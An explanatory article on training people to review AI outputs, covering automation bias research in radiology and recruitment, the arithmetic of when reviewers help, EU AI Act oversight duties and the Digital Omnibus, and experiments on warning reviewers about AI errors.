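# Training people to review AI systems

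## What reviewers of AI output do and how their checking fails

Training people to review AI systems means preparing them to check what a system produces or proposes to do, and to step in when it is wrong. The systems range from software that marks suspicious spots on X-rays to agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long series of actions on a computer. A reviewer (researchers and lawyers often say "overseer") is the person an organisation assigns to do this checking, with the power to accept, change or stop what the system puts forward.

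Laws and companies rely heavily on human reviewers. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, to address the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Companies that sell chatbots warn customers that the system can make mistakes and advise them to check its answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this leaves much of the reviewing to ordinary users. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more strictly, as a deliberate activity for which someone has to assign the role, train the people who fill it and give them a place in the organisation. Those people need enough understanding to see when they should act, and enough control to do it. Reviewers who lack that control provide only the appearance of oversight and bear responsibility for harm they cannot prevent.

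### Approving, watching and sampling

The most direct kind of review is approval of each output. For example, a caseworker reads every letter that an AI system drafts, and no letter goes out until she approves it. This is usually called having a human "in the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping once the volume of decisions grows.

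A reviewer can also watch a system while it runs and intervene when something looks wrong, as a control room operator does with an automated plant. Such a reviewer is "on the loop". This saves labour because the system does not pause for approval, but it depends on sustained attention, and attention fades over time. The reviewer also needs some signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

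Checking a sample afterwards is the cheapest of the three. A quality team might read 200 of the 10,000 answers that a chatbot gave last month. By then any harm to an individual has already happened. But a look across many cases can expose faults that nobody could see in one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the example of a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it before any independent evaluation. When researchers finally checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had met those alerts one patient at a time and were in no position to notice. (The label "over the loop" covers this sort of work, though it usually includes setting the system's objectives as well.)

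Organisations can combine the three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends approving each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people, and monitoring the rest more lightly. For agents, some such mixture is unavoidable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and proposes checkpoints that depend on how risky and reversible an action is. It would also let deployers relax the approvals as an agent proves reliable.

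### Automation bias and its relatives

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking for oneself. For example, someone who used to add up restaurant bills in her head stops once a till prints the total.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following an output that is wrong, as when a driver obeys the satnav and turns into a road that a sign marks as closed. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer sends off a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker underlined nothing. Omission errors seem harder to guard against, since a wrong suggestion at least gives the reviewer something to doubt. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experimental studies, cites one in which people had more trouble noticing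 a target that the AI had missed than noticing a false alarm.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. A parent is complacent if she stops looking in on a sleeping baby because the monitor is on, even though the monitor loses its connection about once a week. Rarely checking a system that almost never fails, however, may be sensible. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) write in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found both complacency and automation bias in novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion bears directly on experiments in Berlin in which people practised with a failing system. Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably. It seems better to keep them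 apart, since complacency concerns how often a person checks and automation bias concerns what she does with the output in front of her.

The goal is calibrated reliance, which means accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. For example, a traveller using a translation app might accept "grilled fish" on a menu but ask the waiter about a main course translated as "old clothes". Distrusting every output is as poorly calibrated as trusting every output. According to Sánchez, a calibrated doctor would form a view before consulting the system, treat its output as one piece of evidence, and look into any disagreement.

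### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how wrong suggestions affect specialists. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image, they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

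| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. They had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience did help when the suggestion was too high, as inexperienced readers followed it significantly more than either of the other groups. Romeo and Conti interpret these results as a difference in commission errors only, with omission errors about equal at every level of experience.

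The study is good evidence that specialists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but its numbers are a poor guide to how much damage this does in routine hospital work. The AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. Sánchez adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the same readers would have done with no suggestion. The top group had only five people.

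A newer experiment includes the missing baseline, readers' performance without the AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read mammograms. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 test cases. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also looked at the images less when they had the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The experiment shows omission error directly, though again with few readers and a test set deliberately rich in AI mistakes.

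Experience sometimes protects reviewers from AI errors more fully than it did in the Dratsch study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed nine readers scans of blood vessels in the brain, some with false AI findings. In 30 readings of scans with false findings, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 19 times without the AI and 7 times with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

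Romeo and Conti's review, which covers almost 20,000 participants, also suggests that professional experience is the most important protection, though an incomplete one. A few of the studies they reviewed found no automation bias. In one, people making decisions about teachers' employment followed the algorithm selectively, when its advice matched their stereotypes, which is a different and arguably worse problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with input from over 100 experts, likewise concludes that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they started out with a more favourable view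 of AI.

AI support can still improve reviewers' results overall. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The harm occurs when the system is wrong, and a reviewer's value depends on how she handles both those cases and the ones where it is right.

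### The arithmetic of useful review

Suppose that a share *e* of a system's outputs is wrong. The reviewer catches a share *d* of the wrong ones, her detection rate, and overturns a share *f* of the correct ones, her false rejection rate. Assume for now that every wrong output she rejects gets corrected and every correct output she rejects gets spoiled. Without her, the share of wrong results is *e*. With her, it is the errors she misses plus the good outputs she ruins:

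*e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

This is smaller than *e* only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The right-hand side is the trouble, because correct outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones. Take a system that is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors. She helps only if *f* stays below 0.012 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.2%. Per 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, the results look like this:

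| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong results at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| *d* = 60%, *f* = 1% | 12 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| *d* = 60%, *f* = 2% | 12 | 19.6 | 27.6 |

So a reviewer who catches most of the errors but wrongly overturns one in fifty correct outputs leaves more wrong results than a colleague who approves everything without reading it. Even the better reviewer removes only about two wrong results per 1,000.

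The condition means that more than half of the outputs a reviewer rejects must be wrong. A reviewer who cannot tell good outputs from bad and rejects at random has *d* equal to *f*, and helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time. The override rate, the share of all outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects, is a poor guide to whether a reviewer helps. It is about 2.2% for the useful reviewer in the table and 3.2% for the harmful one. To measure *d* and *f*, an employer needs to test reviewers on cases with known answers, as airports do with X-ray screeners.

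The reviewer's job gets harder as the system improves. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and she still catches 60% of errors, *f* must stay below 0.3%. She would probably catch less than 60%, though. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer. This is a problem for any plan that keeps a reviewer in place while the system improves. It is also a problem for a plan to withdraw her once she stops finding errors, since she might be finding none because the system is good or because she is missing them.

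Reviewers can do worse than if they had accepted every AI suggestion. If the rates in the Dratsch study held across its last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced readers got about 62% of them right and the very experienced about 71%, while copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) covers over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Disagreements where the AI was right were more common (21% of all decisions against 13%), so per 1,000 decisions people avoided roughly 104 AI errors but rejected about 139 correct AI answers. This is a rough calculation on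 pooled figures, and in some of the datasets people with AI advice did beat the AI alone. But it shows that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance, which is easy to miss when discussion focuses on automation bias.

The two assumptions are somewhat doubtful. If rejecting an output triggers a second opinion, a false rejection may waste only time, not the output itself. Berger and colleagues tested a scheme of this kind, in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

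Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If an error that slips through does ten times as much harm as a spoiled output, the limit on *f* in the example rises from about 1.2% to about 12%. People accept a similar trade in breast screening, where false alarms can outnumber the cancers found. In an interim analysis of the Swedish trial, readers with AI support found about 6 cancers and raised about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women.

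### Competence, accountability and time

A reviewer's *d* and *f* depend on the conditions she works under as well as on her. One condition is competence, which means knowing the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer and the particular system well enough to suspect where it goes wrong. Competence can also decline. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose detection of precancerous growths, in examinations without AI, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI support became routine. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

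Another is whether the reviewer is accountable for the check, to whom, and for what. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested that making users feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias. Gaube and colleagues say the organisation has to decide who is responsible for which part of the oversight before anything goes wrong.

The third condition is time. One study that Romeo and Conti review separated the time people had to look at a case before seeing the AI's answer from the time they had to decide afterwards. People relied more on the AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide, and were more willing to trust their own judgement when they had more time to look beforehand.

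## What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act covers reviewers' competence in some detail, but it covers the other two conditions, accountability and time, less fully. It places duties on organisations and leaves it to employers to hold individual reviewers accountable. Its articles on oversight set no minimum time for a check.

The duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, such as hospitals and banks, which use them. Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education, asylum and biometric identification. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the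 EU market are high-risk.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the Act's main provision on human oversight as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider must deliver a high-risk system in a form that enables reviewers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things, lettered (a) to (e). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), illustrates its guide to the article with a smart insulin pump that proposes each dose for a doctor to approve or adjust before the patient takes it. This example helps show what each ability would involve.

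Point (a) covers understanding what the system can and cannot do, and monitoring it well enough to notice when it behaves oddly. The doctor would need to know how accurate the proposed doses are, which patients they are less reliable for, and that a faulty sensor can feed the system false blood values. She would also need to know what doses are normal for this patient to recognize an abnormal one.

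Point (b) is to "remain aware" of automation bias. A reviewer can learn that the bias exists in a minute, but it is much harder to stay alert to it when checking the fiftieth dose of the day after the first 49 were sound.

Point (c) is to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows a dose with "90% confidence", the doctor has to know whether nine in ten such doses proved right in testing or the figure is only an internal score that nobody has compared with results.

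Under point (d), the reviewer can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. To do this in practice, the reviewer needs both permission and another way of doing the job. A doctor who is allowed to reject the system's recommended dose, for example, also needs to be able to work out a better one.

Point (e) is the ability to intervene, or to stop the system with a button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state. The overseer would have to know where the control is and what happens after she uses it. For example, a patient whose insulin pump has stopped still needs insulin. AESIA wants every system to have an immediate off switch, and mentions a continuity plan for restarting the underlying process.

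Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each catches 60% of false matches, and they err independently, together they catch 84%, because a false match gets through only when both miss it (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%). But either can also wrongly reject a true match, and if each does so 1% of the time, the pair rejects about 2% of true matches. Real pairs probably catch fewer than 84% of false matches, since both people look at the same suggestion and the same pair of similar faces. A false match can do the most damage in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but the rule doesn't apply in those fields where it is disproportionate under EU or national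 law.

### What reviewers should get from the provider and the employer

A reviewer can hardly learn a system's limits unless its provider discloses them. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect and how the provider measured it, and any known circumstances that could lower it. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. They must describe the oversight measures and give users whatever they need to interpret the output.

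The instructions required by Article 13 contain most of the information needed for a capability briefing, which teaches reviewers what a specific system does well, where it fails and how often. But the instructions are addressed to the deployer, so someone there has to adapt them for reviewers. They also describe the accuracy of the system alone. Article 13 doesn't require the provider to report how many of the system's errors reviewers catch.

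Article 26(2), given in full on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article defines none of these words, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Competence presumably means being able to do the job that the system assists with. Training would cover the particular system, and authority would be the power to overrule it without first persuading a manager. Support is the vaguest of the four terms and the only one that could cover time, a manageable caseload or a colleague to ask.

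According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a professional association for privacy specialists, companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26(2). A chart can show that a reviewer exists and whom she reports to, but it is weak evidence of her authority and no evidence of the other three requirements.

Other parts of Article 26 give a reviewer's objections some weight. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

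### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They now apply to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. One stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply are late.

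The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in November 2027 and, as long as its design stays largely the same, use it indefinitely without having to meet Article 26's requirements for its reviewers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

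The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, the duty of AI literacy, which covers AI systems of every risk level. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff using AI had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support" its development, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. According to the recitals, strict duties didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms in particular. Article 4 is the only provision on competence that already applies. According to the European Commission, it took effect on 2 February 2025, and enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026.

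In practice the duty is light. Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's advice on the earlier wording, lists what training should cover at a minimum: what AI is, whether the organisation is a provider or a deployer, and the risks staff should know about, such as invented answers. Firms did not have to test what their staff had learned, and an internal record of attendance was enough. The *AI literacy* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, recommends going further, starting with general basics, then covering the particular systems in use and their risks, and finally training for each role. It also advises firms to evaluate the training. Someone who checks a high-risk system needs the last two stages, and a firm that stops after the first would struggle to show that it had met Article 26(2).

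### Four kinds of competence

The requirements can be grouped by what a reviewer needs to do the work. For example, a recruiter filling an accounting job might have to check a shortlist of the top 20 applicants from an AI system's ranking of 200. Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so this system would normally be high-risk.

| Kind of competence | Where the Act requires it | What the recruiter needs |
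|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject matter | Article 26(2), "competence" | To recognise a good accountant from an unusual CV |
| Knowledge of the system | Article 14(4)(a) and (c), with the instructions under Article 13 | To know what the score measures and which CVs the system reads badly |
| Knowledge of one's own tendency to defer | Article 14(4)(b) | To notice that she has stopped looking below number 20 |
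| Authority to act | Article 14(4)(d) and (e); Article 26(2), "authority" | To interview number 140, or set the ranking aside, without asking permission |

The Act treats the four unevenly. Two of the five abilities and a separate article cover knowledge of the system. Only a single undefined word covers knowledge of the subject matter, although Romeo and Conti's review suggests that this knowledge is the most important protection against automation bias. AESIA partly fills the gap by adding that reviewers must know the business process the system supports.

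The way recruitment tools work helps show what a recruiter needs to know about them. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a typical sequence. Software extracts structured information from each CV and from the job description, and converts both into lists of numbers. It then scores each applicant, usually by how closely the two lists match, and ranks the applicants by score. Human resources staff make the final decision. A recruiter who knows this can see that a low rank may only mean that the software missed a job listed in the second column of a two-column CV, because varied layouts make extraction difficult. The recruiter can also see that a score based on similarity measures how much a CV resembles the job description, rather than how well the applicant would do the job.

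The recruiter may be unable to learn much more about the tool. Punzi and colleagues point out that many such tools run on a general-purpose model from another company, and that this company may not give the tool's provider the technical information it needs. Whatever the provider doesn't know will be missing from the instructions, and then from her training.

The four kinds cover what the recruiter must bring, but she could have all of them and still do a poor check. Her most likely mistake is an omission error, such as never seeing the CV of a strong applicant ranked 140th. To find that applicant, she has to open CVs that the system gave her no reason to open. Reading all 180 CVs below the shortlist would take six hours at two minutes each. Reading a random 30 would take one hour and give her some idea of how often the system ranks strong applicants too low. Her employer has to provide the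 time for either approach, and the only basis for this in the Act is the word "support".

California's rules on automated decision-making define human involvement more briefly. The state's privacy agency adopted them in 2025, and businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. This definition covers authority and knowledge of the system, and implies some knowledge of the subject matter, but it omits the tendency to defer to the system. It is stricter than Article 14 in requiring that the person actually analyse the case, not just be able to. Real human involvement also exempts a tool from California's rules on automated decisions, so businesses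 gain by claiming it, whereas an EU deployer must normally provide oversight on top of its other duties. In this respect, California's rules are closer to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that a decision formally made by a person can still count as automated if she bases it decisively on a machine's score.

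### From duty to training and records

Article 14 doesn't tell an employer what to put in a training course or a file. A European standard, in draft as prEN 18229-1, is supposed to help. It covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, a provider that follows it can presume its system meets the corresponding requirements. The draft was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. The guide has no legal force and is meant to help companies until the standards arrive.

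AESIA recommends training for everyone who works with the system. The training should cover how the designers met the Act's requirements, how to use the monitoring screens, and how the organisation manages the system's risks. AESIA also recommends an evaluation to check that people have absorbed the material, especially when a new version of the system is introduced.

The guide's most concrete idea is a "forced error" mode, a setting the provider builds in to make the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The deployer uses it to test and train reviewers before the system goes live. In the insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right dose. In AESIA's other example, a system that proposes welfare payments suggests an amount that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official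 has to correct it.

With enough of these cases mixed in with correct outputs, a deployer could estimate a reviewer's detection rate and false rejection rate. But AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could harm someone. That is sensible for insulin, but people who know they are being tested are likely to be more careful than usual, so the results will probably overstate how well they review in live use. Airports avoid this problem by inserting test images into screeners' ordinary work.

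AESIA wants the system to log both what it proposed and what the person finally did. These logs are enough to calculate the override rate, but to learn whether the overrides were right, someone has to review a sample of cases and establish the correct answers. AESIA also lists 32 items of documentation, including manuals for the forced error mode and the off switch, and a statement of how much autonomy the system has.

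The guide's advice on autonomy may demand too much of reviewers. It generally recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when the volume is so high that reviewers approve actions without checking them. A welfare office that follows this advice without hiring more officials will have an approval on record for every action, but little idea how many its officials checked.

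### Automation bias as a legal duty

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias (a systematic error in human thinking). The Act names no other bias, and they find little in the drafting history to explain why it names this one. The European Parliament had referred to experiments in which people trusted AI over their own judgement, but the Act's recitals don't include that reference.

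Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. Article 14(4)(b) binds the provider, who controls the system's design, screens and instructions. But automation bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and research links it to factors the provider can't control, such as workload, tiredness, training and accountability for decisions. They therefore read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, arguing that if the legislators thought the bias important enough to name, the "necessary" training and support should include making reviewers aware of it. This reading is plausible, but a deployer could dispute it because Article 26 never mentions the bias.

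They also worry that providers will try to meet the duty just by giving notice, such as by adding a line about automation bias to the manual. They point out that Article 14 requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee, so a measure that changes nothing should not count. A provider that wants to look compliant could also go too far, they warn, and fill the screen with doubts about the system's reliability, which would push reviewers towards rejecting correct outputs. This would harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about.

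Enforcement is harder still, because a court usually looks at one case. Suppose that an attentive reviewer misses 40% of a system's errors and one who habitually defers to the system misses 80%. A single missed error is then only twice as likely from the deferring reviewer as from the attentive one, but missing 16 errors out of 20 is about 800 times as likely (2¹⁶ ÷ 3⁴). Habitual deference is therefore much easier to detect across many decisions than in one, provided that someone has kept the records and knows which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the reviewer's working conditions and the time stamps on decisions.

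It can be hard to know which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the promised 80%. But one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, and an employer could reasonably think the selection fair. EU discrimination law has also tended to judge by context more than by statistics. If the recruiter accepts the list, nobody can say for certain whether the tool made an error and she deferred to it.

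They propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including the opposite tendency to distrust algorithms. They focused on the standards because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. An amendment came a year later but left Article 14 unchanged. It added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission is to issue guidelines, and those guidelines could spell out what deployers must do for their reviewers.

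### Does the law assume an ability that people lack?

Ben Green raised a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that they depend on people reliably catching an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a human reviewer makes a faulty system look safe and gives its vendor and the agency someone else to blame. He proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the system went into use.

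A defender of the AI Act can reply that it requires providers and deployers to help reviewers do their job. Providers must design systems for oversight and disclose their limits, and deployers must choose competent reviewers, train them and give them authority. These duties address the cause if reviewers fail because nobody told them how the system goes wrong or because they aren't allowed to overrule it.

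The reply is fairly convincing for knowledge of the system and for authority, which organisations can supply if they want to. It is weaker for the tendency to defer, which the Act addresses mainly through awareness. On Parasuraman and Manzey's account, awareness is not enough. The duties also don't meet Green's demand for evidence, because nothing in Articles 13, 14 or 26 obliges anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch, before or after a system goes into use. AESIA's forced error mode would produce such a measurement, but it is a recommendation in a non-binding guide.

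## Experiments on telling reviewers how a system fails

The AI Act's provisions on oversight assume that people who know a system can be wrong will catch more of its mistakes. Researchers can test this by warning one group but not another and counting how many wrong outputs each accepts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind. Among people using the AI, warnings helped in the first two experiments but made little difference in the third.

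### Warnings in an invented medical task

Participants played doctors diagnosing Lindsay Syndrome, a disease the researchers invented so that nobody would have prior beliefs about it. They classified pictures of tissue samples as positive or negative according to whether dark or light cells were more common. The split was never closer than 60 to 40 in this part of the task, so a careful person could see the right answer. Everyone had to pass a practice round first.

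Participants then classified 60 samples, each with a "positive" or "negative" label that supposedly came from an AI system. The label was wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark cells in the first experiment, or 60% in the other two, and right on every other sample. The researchers kept the mistakes out of the first ten samples so that participants would not form a bad first impression of the system. Finally, participants classified 25 more samples without AI labels.

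The first experiment compared two ways of stating the same accuracy. Of 175 university students, 64 read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read nothing about accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can make biased or mistaken recommendations. The third, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI's help.

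The table gives the share of mistakes on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups of about equal size.

| Experiment and group | People | Mistakes with the AI on | Mistakes after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no accuracy figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
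| 2: no warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

If we treat the students as reviewers, the "20% wrong" group had a detection rate of about 87%, compared with 71% for students who read no figure. This difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples, by which time the students who read no figure were following the AI more often. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance. Vicente and Matute nonetheless recommend highlighting errors. They also cite an earlier experiment by Kim and Song, in which either figure made people less willing to accept a system's advice and the wording made no difference. Stating accuracy as an error rate takes no extra effort, so it seems worth doing, but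 the evidence for it is weak.

The students also estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had read no figure came closest, estimating 22% on average when the true rate was 17%, but they also followed its wrong labels most often. Having a fair idea of how often the system failed didn't help them enough on the samples it got wrong.

The general warning roughly halved mistakes in the second experiment and hardly changed them in the third. Both experiments used the same task and warning, so the real effect probably lies in between. In the pooled data, the mistake rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it.

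In the third experiment's most important result, people who never had the AI misclassified only 4% of the samples in question, while warned people with the AI misclassified 32%. Across all 60 samples, people averaged about 1.9 mistakes without the AI and 3.8 with the AI and a warning. The AI alone would have made 10. So warned people corrected most of the AI's mistakes, but they would have done better without it.

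This result depends on the task being very easy for people. In breast screening, where specialists miss cancers, an imperfect system can still improve the overall result. Vicente and Matute accept that their task was easy but point out that employers also introduce AI to save labour on work that people already do well.

Warned participants did about as well as unwarned ones on the samples that the AI labelled correctly, but participants could settle any doubt by looking at the picture again. A reviewer who cannot easily find the right answer may respond to a warning by rejecting good outputs. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

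### Mistakes that remain after the AI is gone

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after the researchers switched it off. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning then misclassified 24% of the samples of the kind it had got wrong, while people who had never used it misclassified 6%. Vicente and Matute describe this as inheriting the AI's bias.

A likely explanation is that the system's mistakes were consistent. A participant saw the same kind of sample with the same wrong label ten times, and could easily conclude that she had misjudged the boundary. Random mistakes would have been harder to learn. People who had used the AI also leaned towards its side when they classified new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer.

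Warned people made this mistake less often once the AI was off. In the second experiment, the rates were 14% with a warning and 28% without. In the third, they were 15% and 24%, a difference that chance could explain. But the warned group in that experiment also wasn't clearly worse than people who had never had the AI. In the first two experiments, the warning didn't measurably change how people classified the evenly split samples. The whole session took about 14 minutes, so the experiments don't show how long an inherited bias lasts in someone who has used a system for a year.

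Inherited bias makes some common safeguards weaker than they look. If an office switches off a faulty system and returns to manual work, its staff may repeat the system's errors. A second reviewer who has used the same system may have learned the same mistake as the first. And an employer who measures a system's accuracy against the judgement of people who work with it every day may count some of its errors as correct.

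### More checking, same choices

The tissue samples showed participants everything they needed, but in most jobs a reviewer has to look for the evidence, and a warning might work by making her look harder. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested this in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (2023) with 93 people, most of them students, who acted as human resources staff. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and each participant had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. Both times, the researchers made the dashboard overrate two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrate one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister".

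A control group of 28 read only about how the dashboard worked. Another 33 also read how the AI had assessed the applications, that similar systems had made errors, and that they should check all relevant information before deciding. The remaining 32 read that data protection law required them to verify the assessment, that the decision was their responsibility, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

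Information about errors did make people check more. For the first job, that group opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information on applicants, compared with 8 in the control group. But it didn't significantly improve their choices:

| Group | Correct choices out of 5, first job | Correct choices out of 5, second job |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Information about errors | 4.39 | 4.39 |
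| Information about responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 |

Telling reviewers about responsibility did not change how much they checked or what they chose. The group that knew about errors rated its own decisions at 4.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 in the control group. An employer who judged the warning by asking staff how well they were reviewing would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

One reason for the lack of improvement is that the control group already chose more than four of the five correctly, which left little room to do better. Another may be that people searched in the wrong place. Kupfer and colleagues had designed the dashboard so that its mistakes could be found in the pages on each applicant's background. For the second job, however, people did most of their extra checking in transcripts of applicants answering a chatbot's questions about their personality. They were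 told to check everything, but not that education was the weak point. A warning that the dashboard does not recognise some academic titles would have been shorter and probably more useful.

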